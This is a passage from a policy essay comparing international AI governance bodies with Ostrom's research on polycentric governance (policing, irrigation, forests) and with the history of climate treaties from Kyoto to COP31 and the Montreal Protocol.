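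None of these maps shows how many states take part in any initiative. A UN advisory body counted the parties to seven leading AI initiatives in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all of them. The report found that 118 states belonged to none, while Chesterman, the body's principal researcher, writes that fully a hundred did. The count covered initiatives outside the UN, so these countries may still have had a forum for AI, but they had no part in the texts that rich countries were using as models. Many of them have since gained a seat in the Geneva Dialogue or WAICO, though neither can yet make binding rules.

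### Corrections or retreats?

When governments change an AI body, they usually present the change as an improvement. It is a correction if it deals with a fault somebody found in the old arrangement, and a retreat if the members have just given up the original aim. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a government that has lost interest in a rule can often point to a real fault in it.

By 2025 Britain and the United States had both renamed their AI safety institutes, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That same year, the summit series that began at Bletchley Park replaced "safety" in its title with "action". Chesterman reports that many attendees thought it had become more of a trade show for AI than a forum on managing it. India, the next host, emphasised AI's impact and sharing its benefits among nations. This may have corrected a real fault for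 countries that had felt left out, since the early summits had concentrated on the concerns of a few rich states. But nobody had shown that the safety work was unnecessary or that another forum was ready to take it over.

Testing continued under the new names. The American centre had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so that it could evaluate their models before release. A month later, an executive order set up a separate arrangement under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies and only a consultative role to the centre's parent institute, so the institute that has tested models for longest may lose influence over the work. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention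 testing, and that nobody yet knows whether the two arrangements will be connected.

The EU's AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. In 2026 the EU delayed these duties by 16 months, while the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August as planned. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. This reason has some merit, since companies would otherwise have had to follow the rules without knowing what counted as compliance.

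However, the duties had never applied, so the delay cannot have been a response to evidence about whether they prevented harm or what they cost. By the option-value argument, waiting is useful only if the EU learns something in those 16 months, which it will have done if the standards are ready and regulators have tried them out. If companies and governments use the time to ask for another delay, the postponement will look more like a retreat. The EU had to go through its legislature to make the change, so there is at least a public record and a new date.

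Export controls show how fast a single government can reverse itself, which lets it correct an error within months but also make a new one just as quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy of it) of certain advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the controls on advanced chips. Both decisions affected other countries, which had no vote on either.

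The G7's silence on the Hiroshima process is the hardest to classify. The leaders neither repealed nor criticised the code. If they keep ignoring it, companies may gradually stop reporting without any decision that someone could challenge or reverse. Bodies with weak mandates are vulnerable to this kind of decline, which leaves later officials with no record of what went wrong.

### Companies at the table

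AI companies have gained formal seats in international bodies. In July 2026 the head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, launched the AI for Good Global Commission with the president of Rwanda and the chief executive of Salesforce. The commission has about 44 members, including heads of state and government, heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Cohere and Qualcomm.

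Companies can influence this commission directly because some of them are members. At its first meeting, the commission made it its priority to connect the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which would benefit them and also create customers for several member companies. The companies may simply agree with this aim, which the ITU has long held, so the choice does not prove that they control the commission. A better test will be whether the commission ever takes up a subject that its corporate members would rather avoid, such as compulsory testing or liability for damage.

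In an unprecedented move, France also invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral AI, along with several start-ups, to a working lunch with the leaders at the G7 summit in June. They discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. The leaders then left the Hiroshima code for AI developers out of their texts, but there is no evidence that the lunch caused the omission. The influence companies gain from an invitation is also easier to undo than that of a permanent seat, because next year's host can invite different guests.

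Technical committees get less attention than summits but may matter more. The ITU admits companies as members of its standards work, and one of its study groups is developing benchmarks for AI. The people who write a benchmark strongly influence which models appear safe or capable, and those best qualified to write one often work for the companies whose models it will measure. A committee might write a worse test without them, but if it relies on them, their employers might already know how to pass it.

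At the ITU's summit in July, a Chinese research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and equipment for evaluating models. Shared methods would make results easier to compare between countries, but a flaw in a benchmark that everyone used would be harder to notice, as it was with the single testing threshold.

Independent evidence would help protect any of these forums against capture. Participants in the Forum for Cooperation on AI generally agreed that independent evaluators are needed beyond the safety institutes, as is more data on how AI systems behave in real use, but they saw obstacles to collecting that data. The American system of early access to models is no substitute for independent evidence. Chesterman notes that it is voluntary and that its benchmarking process is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether officials were too lenient with a company.

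### Governments as sponsors

WAICO and Pax Silica each depend heavily on one government. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and was the first to ratify its agreement. In June 2026, Guey and colleagues noted that nobody had yet defined who would fund the organisation or make its decisions. If China pays most of the budget and lends many of the staff, it will be able to discourage decisions it dislikes without a formal veto.

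The United States has similar means of influence over Pax Silica. Its State Department coordinates the group and offered funding for projects in July 2026. It expected to make three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, using money from a fund that Congress originally created to support the semiconductor industry. Partners that want this funding have a reason to follow American priorities.

Neither case shows capture, because both governments founded their groups to advance aims they had announced. Capture would become a danger later if WAICO adopted technical standards that favoured Chinese suppliers while claiming to serve every member, or if Pax Silica used a system for certifying shipments to punish a country over an unrelated dispute.

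Guey and colleagues see WAICO as an example of competitive regime creation, in which states dissatisfied with existing institutions build a new one to contest their rules. They think it is most likely to act as a caucus, where developing countries agree on positions to take to larger forums. It could also compete with the UN for those countries' loyalty, although Chinese statements present the UN as the main venue for global rules.

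Rivalry between sponsors can help correct mistakes. A country that distrusts one group's standard may have another to turn to, and each side has a reason to publicise the other's failures. But a rival's criticism is easy to dismiss as propaganda, and neither side has much reason to admit its own mistakes. To learn from each other, they would need to exchange incident reports or test results in a form both trusted. The UN panel might help with this, because its members come from all five UN regions and it belongs to neither sponsor.

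### Does the arrangement matter if companies decide?

Chesterman doubts that institutional design is the main problem. He reviews Matthijs Maas's 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, which explores how a fragmented set of institutions might adapt to AI. Chesterman complains that Maas keeps discussing what "we" should do about AI (the word "we" appears more than 400 times) without explaining why those who hold power would do it. The few companies that make the main decisions about advanced AI also control much of the computing power and cloud services it needs, and they would keep making those decisions whether states had one agency or a hundred overlapping bodies.

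The UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact supports this point. In it, states committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. Chesterman adds that companies have increasingly accepted regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals, and that much of the economy now depends on their success. A government may hesitate to enforce a rule if it fears that a fall in the value of a few companies would hurt everyone else.

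But governments have power over companies too, as Chesterman accepts. American chip controls have limited who can train the most advanced models. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. This puts considerable pressure on companies, although to remove limits rather than add them. The objection is therefore strongest for states without a large AI industry, control over chips or a market that is important to AI companies.

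According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. This suggests that an international body, whether centralized or polycentric, could constrain the leading companies only as far as these two governments helped it or at least did not protect the companies from it. The other 191 UN members would give a body wider support by joining it, and many of them could refuse to buy a product it had judged unsafe, but they could not stop anyone from building that product.

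The choice between one body and many still affects what these other states can find out. A small country cannot inspect an American or Chinese laboratory by itself. It might learn about a dangerous model from a central agency, if the United States and China allowed that agency to publish its findings. With several bodies, it might get the same information from any that had gained access, and could compare their accounts. In both cases, someone outside the company has to see the model first. In the United States, which has most of the computing power, access before release depends on voluntary agreements with developers.

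## City police and irrigation: where the polycentric argument comes from

Much of the evidence for polycentric governance comes from studies of policing in American suburbs and irrigation in Nepal. People there could usually see what their neighbours were doing, but AI developers can rarely see what other developers are doing. Whether the evidence applies to AI depends largely on differences like this one.

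### Police departments, small and large

In the 1950s, many American scholars thought that metropolitan areas had too many governments. According to Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), these critics called the political map of a metropolis a "crazy-quilt pattern" and wanted to merge its parts into larger units, ideally with one dominant centre. One name for this ideal was "Gargantua". The three replied that only research on particular cities could show whether the overlapping authorities already worked as a system.

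The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Vincent Ostrom's wife and later a Nobel laureate in economics, did much of that research. In the 1960s she studied a groundwater basin on the Californian coast, where users had pumped out so much water that seawater was flowing in. The water companies and city utilities met every month in a private association, faced each other in court, and eventually asked the legislature and the voters for a special district to refill the basin.

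In the 1970s she and her colleagues studied the police. Reformers expected large departments to give better service for the money, as large factories often make cheaper goods. To test this, the researchers compared similar neighbourhoods in the same metropolitan area, some with a small department and some with a large one. They rode in patrol cars. *Riding in Cars with Boys* describes how they also surveyed residents, so they could judge a department by the service people received.

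They made these comparisons in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated them in Grand Rapids and Nashville. They measured several aspects of performance and never found a large, centralised department that outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods.

A later study of 80 metropolitan areas found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people, so there was little of the duplication that reformers complained about. Areas with many departments doing direct work, such as patrols, got more output from the same staff and equipment. But radio communications and crime laboratories were more efficient in areas with only a few providers. The most efficient arrangement combined many small departments with a few large shared services.

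An AI equivalent might be a few expensive testing laboratories serving many governments that each make their own rules. This would work only if governments could switch laboratories. Suburbs that bought services from a larger producer could change the contract if they were dissatisfied, an option that neighbourhoods inside a large city lacked.

The research also depended on the variety in department size that reformers wanted to remove. If they had merged every department in the 1950s, researchers could not have compared small departments with large ones twenty years later.

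The matched comparisons have limits. People who choose to live in a small suburb may differ from otherwise similar people nearby in ways that the researchers missed. The findings also may not apply to AI. A bad police patrol mostly harms the people it is supposed to serve, who have good reason to complain, while a country that lets its companies release a dangerous AI model may harm people who have no vote there.

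### Canals, forests and tokens

In Nepal, farmers built and run some irrigation systems, and the government runs others. Starting in 1988, Elinor Ostrom, Ganesh Shivakoti and Paul Benjamin collected written studies of both kinds and recorded the same facts about each. Colleagues then visited the sites to check the records and add missing facts.

Wai Fung Lam used the data to compare the canals' physical condition, the harvests, and how much water reached farmers at the far end in different seasons. Water at the far end is a good test of fairness, because farmers near the source can take theirs first. After allowing for environmental differences, Lam found in 1998 that farmer-run systems did significantly better on all three measures. Other researchers later confirmed the result with 229 systems.

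It is easy to see how farmers in a system like this correct bad rules. A farmer with a dry field notices the problem quickly, and the people who must agree to a new rule meet every year and can ask a neighbouring village what it does. An official in a distant agency may hear of the problem late and lose nothing by ignoring it. Still, the comparison may make farmer-run systems look better than they are, since the worst ones could have collapsed before anyone studied them.

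Ostrom also tested cooperation in the laboratory, with Roy Gardner and James Walker. Eight students each received tokens, which they could invest at a fixed return or in a shared resource that paid less per token once the group overused it. The group earned most by putting 36 tokens into the resource. Game theory predicted that a group of players who thought only of their own earnings would put in 64. In the experiment, groups whose members couldn't talk to each other put in even more.

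When the players could talk face to face between rounds, they earned much more, although nothing forced them to keep their promises. When they could fine each other but not talk, they lost most of their gains to the spending on fines. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the highest possible amount.

A version with Colombian villagers tested an outside rule. In five villages, people could discuss how much time to spend harvesting from an imaginary forest. In another five, the researchers limited harvesting time to what was best for the group, but each player had only a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected each round. The villagers with the rule harvested more than those who could talk. This is a warning about treaties with weak inspections, though it doesn't show how a well-enforced rule would have worked.

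Local control does not guarantee success, and who owns a forest seems to matter less than whether anyone monitors it. A comparison of 163 forests found no significant difference in density between government-protected forests and others, whether public, private or communal. A study of 178 groups of forest users found that forests were denser where users monitored more.

### Eight principles and a test

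Ostrom hoped to find specific rules that successful communities shared, but gave up after her team recorded 27 different rules about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do. In 1990 she proposed eight broader "design principles" that seemed to distinguish lasting arrangements from failures. They concern common-pool resources, such as fisheries and canals, where one person's use leaves less for others and it is hard to keep people out.

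Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies relevant to the principles. They also coded 77 cases, splitting each of three principles in two. In the table, a case fits a principle if the principle was present and management succeeded, or if it was absent and management failed. The totals differ because many case descriptions didn't mention every principle.

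| Principle | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| 1b. It is clear where the resource ends | 29 | 13 |
| 2a. Rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| 2b. Users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Most users can take part in changing the rules | 36 | 13 |
| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 50 | 13 |
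| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| 5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is | 25 | 11 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 |
| 7. Governments respect users' right to organise | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Small organisations sit within larger ones | 34 | 17 |

Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. Accountable monitors had the best ratio. Of the 28 communities that had them, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 without them. Two forests in Nepal suggest why. In one, households paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, users had no part in supervising them, and people were starting to take too much wood.

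The principle closest to polycentric governance, the layering of small organisations within larger ones, had the weakest support. About two-thirds of the communities with layered organisations succeeded, compared with 4 of the 11 without. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The results are weak evidence for building many levels of AI governance, but they are much better evidence for making inspectors answer to the people they protect.

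The figures also don't prove that the principles cause success. Cox and colleagues relied on the original researchers' judgements of both the rules and the results, and a researcher who admires a community may describe both generously. The condition of a resource can also affect whether people adopt the principles. In one sample of 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already doing badly.

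Some critics accept that the principles work for villages but doubt that they apply to anything much larger. Cox and colleagues did not test large systems and were unsure whether the principles apply to them. But they thought that fair sharing of costs, ways to settle disputes and participation in rule-making could plausibly work at higher levels too.

### From cities to the whole world

Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, applied the argument to climate change. She began with city services, which had turned out to need small and medium-sized units as well as large ones, although reformers had once assumed that only the largest mattered. Many analysts, she argued, now similarly assumed that only a global treaty mattered for the climate.

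The standard theory predicts that nobody will pay to cut emissions unless an outside authority makes them, because everyone shares the benefit whether or not they pay. Ostrom replied that some of the benefit is local. A family that insulates its house has lower heating bills, and a city with less traffic has cleaner air. Families and cities therefore have a reason to cut emissions before there is a treaty.

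Trust can then lead them to do more than their own interest requires. People will make short-term sacrifices if they see a long-term benefit and believe that most others are doing their part. Ostrom thought trust was easier to build in small and medium-sized groups, which could then exchange information with other groups.

Trial and error is the part of the polycentric argument most relevant to correcting mistakes. Different places try different policies, measure the results and copy what works. In 2005, for example, representatives of 18 large cities went to London and looked at its charge for driving in the centre. A city that wanted to adopt the charge did not need permission from the others.

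Ostrom admitted that polycentric systems have weaknesses. A factory may respond to a strict rule by moving its production and emissions to a country with a lax one, which she called leakage. The developer who released a small AI model from a country with the old testing threshold did much the same. Inconsistent rules can also leave each market too small to repay investment in cleaner technology. And some governments and companies will free-ride, leaving others to cut emissions.

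Her other two concerns were poor certification and gaming of the rules. A review of 93 projects that earned carbon credits found that most of the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked and spent only a few hours on each case. Some refrigerant makers could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a waste gas as from selling refrigerants. Both examples come from a scheme set up under the Kyoto Protocol, a global treaty, so they are stronger evidence against badly supervised certification than against having many centres.

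Ostrom called a treaty a major step that leaders should take as soon as they could agree. She did not think local action could replace one, but she objected to waiting for it. She also gave larger units a continuing role in dealing with free riders, discrimination and "local tyrants", so she did not assume that small bodies are safe from capture.

The point about local benefits applies to only part of AI policy. A government that tests AI tools before its hospitals buy them protects its own patients, whatever other countries do. But if it makes its leading developers slow down, its industry bears most of the burden while the whole world shares the safety benefit. Governments therefore have the weakest local motive to adopt the rules that would require the most sacrifice.

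### Who has power among the many centres?

Several environmental policy researchers think this literature pays too much attention to how many centres there are and too little to who controls them. *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (Morrison, Adger and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of power. Power by design is the formal authority to make rules, raise taxes and distribute money. Pragmatic power is the discretion of the people who interpret, apply and monitor the rules. Framing power is the ability to shape how others understand a problem, for instance through lobbying or the press.

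A diagram of institutions usually shows only formal powers, but people could weaken the effect of the EU's water directive without changing its text. The directive gives national governments common goals and leaves the detailed plans to authorities in each river basin. In some basins, according to research that Morrison and colleagues cite, local officials close to farming interests used their discretion to weaken the standards. Farm groups also presented the directive as interference from Brussels.

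A UN scheme that pays developing countries to protect forests had similar trouble. National governments, local elites and foreign carbon traders used its several points of access to bypass safeguards for indigenous communities and take rights and benefits for themselves. Local organisations also used them to help indigenous groups obtain more secure land rights, though the two sides did not benefit equally.

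Morrison and colleagues argue that having many institutions can protect a system but can also enable and hide manipulation. They describe two ways a system can go wrong without a formal decision. In "drift", a failure of correction, it does not adapt when circumstances change. In "conversion", which can be a form of capture, powerful actors turn it to new goals. An outsider would have difficulty detecting either in AI governance if every body kept publishing the same principles.

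Tiffany Morrison's main example is the Great Barrier Reef. Australia's national government, the state of Queensland and the UN's list of World Heritage sites all have a part in protecting it. Morrison (2017), in *Evolving polycentric governance of the Great Barrier Reef*, points out that many studies look at such a system only once, soon after its design or as it emerges, so they cannot show whether it lasts. Morrison (2017), in *The Great Barrier Reef's safety net is becoming more complex*, followed the reef over time and found that its governance had become more complicated and less effective.

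Climate change, which no reef authority can stop, has also damaged the reef, so complexity may not be entirely to blame. A later study by Morrison and Bodin, *Building blocks of polycentric governance*, found that adding new forums allowed more people to take part and let each forum specialise, but could also split up the system's capacity to resolve conflicts and adapt to new problems. This finding is a serious problem for the view that additional AI bodies would make mistakes easier to correct.

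Shared decisions can also make it hard to tell who is responsible for a failure. *Characterizing governance models for upscaling wetland restoration* lists this among the weaknesses of polycentric systems and notes that a clear hierarchy can speed up urgent decisions. If a dangerous AI model got past four oversight bodies, each might reasonably have thought that another was checking it.

Morrison and colleagues suggest matching the arrangement to the problem. Highly decentralised systems may suit familiar problems where people agree on the solution and have roughly equal power. More centralised systems, still with several centres, may suit new problems where people disagree and power is very unequal. Advanced AI looks like the second kind of problem, given how far the United States and China lead in computing power, but Morrison and colleagues offer the idea as a proposal for future research.

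### AI papers that borrow the argument

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a "federalized, polycentric" system for governing AI. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies, and want each of the four to check the others. They base the system on constitutional government, with its separation of powers and federal levels. They limit the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies, because checks and balances need a political structure that can distribute power; no such structure exists above states.

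The separation of powers suggests that capture is harder when many actors can each block a decision, because anyone seeking control has to win over all of them. But a company that only wants to keep an old rule needs just one ally with a veto, as the testing threshold showed.

The police studies don't support spreading vetoes across many bodies. A suburb could reorganise its patrols without asking the next suburb, and a department that served some special interest had no authority in neighbouring suburbs. Residents were protected because each department could act separately and because residents could compare departments and switch. Ten AI bodies that must all approve a change are closer to a single agency with ten veto players than to ten police departments.

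*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles inside companies, as rules to keep AI agents working for the organisation that uses them. The theory comes from evolutionary biology. Selfish members often do well within a group, even though groups whose members cooperate often do better than other groups. Rules such as graduated penalties can favour cooperation by making selfishness less rewarding.

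This is a more natural use of the principles than international governance, because a company can decide which agents to admit, record what they do and remove them. Competition between companies may also reward those whose agents cooperate. This reasoning is less encouraging for states, because a group that includes every state has no rival group, which leaves less to offset the advantage selfish states have within it.

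Other AI researchers worry about too much variety. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report funded by Google's charitable arm, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) point to a collection of more than 1,400 standards related to AI. They say companies don't know which ones to follow and may seek out the most convenient regulator. They recommend deliberate overlap, such as several countries writing the same standard into their laws. This would supply some of the shared rules that a polycentric system needs, but it would somewhat reduce the variety that helps people find errors.

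### Do the original conditions hold for AI?

The farmers in Nepal and the students in the laboratory dealt with the same people repeatedly. This is also fairly true of advanced AI, because only a few companies build the leading models and their executives and officials meet often. But elections and resignations replace the people who have learned to trust each other. A government that expects one breakthrough to give it a lasting lead also has less reason to care how others will treat it later.

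A bigger problem is that AI development is harder to observe than irrigation. In one Peruvian community, farmers irrigate the fields section by section, so everyone can see who is taking water. A company trains a model inside a data centre, and outsiders may not learn that it skipped a safety test until something goes wrong. Governments could make some of this visible by requiring companies to report large training runs and serious accidents. The laboratory players managed with only the group's total after each round, which was enough to tell them that somebody had broken a promise. Companies' reported totals would help in the same way only if someone independent could check them.

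AI also lacks the clear boundaries of a canal, where the users know who may take water and can turn others away. Governments can draw such boundaries around advanced chips and data centres, which are physical and expensive, so an agreement among the owners of large data centres could resemble an irrigation association. An agreement about models already in public circulation could not, because governments cannot draw boundaries around a model that anyone can download and copy.

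The last condition is easy to overlook. Californian water users could go to court or to a legislature, and American suburbs had state governments above them. In northern New Mexico, irrigation communities still share water under agreements they reached in court more than a century ago.

The EU has such a background, because its member states accept common laws and a court that can enforce them. Its national AI regulators could compare methods, contract with shared laboratories and take their disputes to that court, much as the suburbs did. The United States and China have no court above them that could make either one open a data centre to inspectors or stop a training run. Each could still threaten to restrict trade or withhold technology, but the penalty would depend on which government was stronger as well as which had broken the rule.

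## Climate: from one treaty to many institutions

Climate change is another problem on which no court has authority over the largest powers. Governments first tried to address it through one treaty, which they expected to strengthen over time. They now rely on voluntary pledges and many separate institutions. They still use one central treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to protect the ozone layer, and have tightened it repeatedly.

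### From Kyoto to Paris

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change took effect in 1994 without binding limits on emissions. Its members meet every year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. At the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, they generally agreed that the developed countries' commitments were inadequate.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for developed countries for 2008–2012, but it could take effect only after ratification by countries that had produced 55% of the developed world's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States, with more than a third of those emissions, refused to ratify. This gave Russia an effective veto, since the remaining countries could not reach 55% without it. Russia ratified in 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

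The next correction took even longer. Kyoto set no limits for developing countries, including China, which had become the largest emitter by the time the first limits applied. In Doha in December 2012, members agreed on new limits for 2013–2020, again only for developed countries, and Japan and Russia declined to take any. The Doha Amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of Kyoto's members and only took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The EU had kept to its new limit without waiting for the amendment to take effect.

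Many governments had hoped to replace Kyoto with a broader treaty at Copenhagen in 2009. Instead, a small group of leaders wrote a short accord under which countries would list their own pledges, and the full conference failed to adopt it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept national pledges. Each member decides what to promise and must submit a new pledge every five years, following a collective review called the global stocktake. Members face no penalty for making a weak pledge or missing it. The agreement took effect less than eleven months after it was adopted, partly because it required so little of any one country.

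### Why one country can block a decision

Most UN bodies try to reach consensus but can vote as a last resort. Officials preparing for the Berlin conference proposed the same rule for climate, with a two-thirds majority needed to win a vote. As Depledge recounts in *Guest post* (2024), a history of the convention's decision-making, oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected because they wanted to be able to block any strong new agreement. American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised them and passed notes to their delegates during meetings. The chair eventually banned anyone without a government badge from the floor.

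Rich countries also helped prevent a voting rule. The United States and France wanted consensus on financial decisions, because developing countries could outvote the donors. An emerging compromise would have required separate majorities among donors and recipients, but the United States and some EU countries rejected it. The conference therefore never adopted its rules of procedure. Members have applied the draft rules ever since, except the one on voting. Adopting that rule would itself take consensus, so any country that benefits from its absence can block it.

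Nobody has defined consensus for these talks. It usually means that no country states an objection, but the chair decides what counts as one. The results have varied:

| Conference | Who objected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Six countries | The conference did not adopt the accord |
| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | The chair overruled it |
| Doha, 2012 | Russia, with support from Belarus and Ukraine | The chair ignored the request to speak |
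| Paris, 2015 | Nicaragua | The chair declared the agreement adopted without calling on it |
| Katowice, 2018 | Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States | They blocked a text "welcoming" a scientific report on 1.5°C |
| Glasgow, 2021 | Mainly China, India and South Africa | The "phaseout" of coal became a "phase down" |

Each country therefore has something close to a veto, but a chair can override a small country more safely than a large one. Russia responded to its treatment in Doha by demanding a review of decision-making, and the dispute paralysed one of the convention's permanent bodies for a whole 2013 session.

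The latest failure came at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, when the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the main political text. The text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The vulnerable countries included the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Belize and Panama, according to *The COP We Need #6* (2026) by Goodfellow, a campaigner for voting reform. Saudi Arabia had insisted on removing the wording on fossil fuels, according to an Australian minister quoted in Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #7* (2026).

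Majority voting might not have helped the island states. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, an account from the advocacy group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for the collapse and report that many developing countries were willing to accept the text. A majority could therefore have passed it over the islands' objections. Consensus protected the islands from a decision they thought dangerous, but it also gave oil exporters the power to weaken the draft beforehand.

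Members could get around the deadlock over voting by amending the convention itself, which takes a three-quarters majority. UNFCCC's *Revised proposal from Papua New Guinea and Mexico* (2011) sets out an amendment that would allow other decisions by the same majority as a last resort. The amendment would bind only the governments that ratified it, which could leave members under different voting rules. It never gained enough support, and COP31 set it aside again on its first day. Panama threatened to use its near veto against any decision that did not open the way to majority voting. Talks on the subject ended without agreement.

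On 3 December the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, announced plans for more continuity between conferences and more diplomacy during the year. These changes leave consensus in place (The Straits Times, *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks*, 2026), and the dispute over voting has now lasted 31 years.

### The case for a regime complex

While the UN talks struggled, governments worked on climate change elsewhere. In a lecture at the London School of Economics, *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane (2010) listed agreements between pairs of countries, such as the one between Norway and Indonesia, along with World Bank funds and possible rules for financial markets. In a paper of the same title, Keohane and Victor (2011) explained why so many institutions had appeared and why this might be an advantage.

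Part of their explanation is that governments want different things, and those most willing to act can move ahead with a few partners instead of waiting for everyone. Governments also hesitate to sign a comprehensive binding deal when they don't know what it will cost or whether others will comply. Protecting forests requires an institution with different members and skills from one that regulates carbon markets. And it is easier to give a new task to an existing organisation than to found one, so climate policy spread through bodies that governments had created for other purposes.

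Victor and Keohane, in an online version of *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, argue that a regime complex can be more flexible and adaptable than any politically feasible comprehensive regime. Flexibility lets countries with different interests and abilities accept different rules. Adaptability lets governments change one part when they learn something new, without renegotiating everything. They were comparing the complex with a treaty governments might actually have signed, which would probably have been weak, and not with an ideal one. Nobody can test this directly, because governments never signed such a treaty.

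The advantage also depends on how well the parts work. In a 2010 version of the paper, Keohane and Victor proposed six criteria:

- Coherence: the institutions support each other instead of working at cross purposes.
- Effectiveness: they achieve results.
- Determinacy: members can tell what the rules require.
- Sustainability: the arrangement can survive political and economic shocks.
- Accountability: those who run it have to answer for what they do.
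- Epistemic quality: the rules fit the scientific evidence and change with it.

They concluded that the climate institutions of the time did not meet these criteria. They also wanted the UN convention to remain as an umbrella institution, providing a legal framework, information and a place to negotiate. Their proposal is therefore closer to polycentric governance than to fragmentation without shared rules.

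There is some evidence of order among the many climate institutions. *Order out of Chaos (2020)* mapped the private rules that companies and other organisations use to manage carbon, and found that public rules clearly anchored them. This makes private schemes easier to compare, but it also means a mistake in the public rules can spread to all of them. The credits that rewarded refrigerant makers for destroying a waste gas were a mistake of this kind.

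### What the reviews have changed

If the complex adapts well, pledges should become stronger as members learn that existing ones are too weak. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has measured the shortfall every year since 2010. According to its October 2026 report, as summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), global emissions must fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 if warming is to peak at about 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. Current pledges would cut emissions by only 11–15%, even if every country met them.

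That leaves a gap of 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2035, according to UNEP's text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The gap to a path that stays below 2°C is 6 billion tonnes. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. UNEP had to change the path it measures against because it is too late to limit warming to 1.5°C without first exceeding it by a substantial margin. Measured against the old path, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. Governments can still strengthen their pledges, but avoiding that overshoot would have required earlier cuts.

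The outlook did improve over a longer period. A draft decision from COP31, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), compares projections of more than 4°C of warming before Paris with about 2.6°C under current national plans. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that. Paris may have contributed, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. But solar and wind power grew faster than even optimistic forecasters expected, and nobody can observe how quickly they would have grown without Paris.

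The latest five-year round is a more direct test of the review process. By 18 November 2026, 167 members had submitted new pledges. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) found that the pledges made by then had "barely moved the needle". Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.6°C of warming if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as before the round closed. Under current policies it projects 2.7°C, slightly more than it projected in 2021–2024.

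The emissions gap persists because each government has to decide whether to pay for emissions cuts whose benefits it will share with the world. Vetoes are not the cause, since any country can strengthen its own pledge without permission, and neither is a lack of information, since UNEP publishes the size of the gap every year. Elinor Ostrom was right that some benefits are local, but those benefits have not been enough to close the gap.

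The complex adapts more easily where countries already want to act. At Antalya, while the main text was failing, around 80 countries signed a target for electricity to supply 35% of the energy consumers use by 2035. Other groups are developing plans to move away from fossil fuels. These countries could act without Saudi Arabia's consent but could not make it follow them.

### A treaty that members can adjust

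Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists and technical experts assess the evidence for the members at least every four years. If they find the limits too weak, members can tighten them through an unusual provision called the adjustment clause.

Members must first try to agree by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. The original text, from the Ozone Secretariat, also required this majority to represent at least half of total consumption of the chemicals. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and no national parliament has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after members receive official notice.

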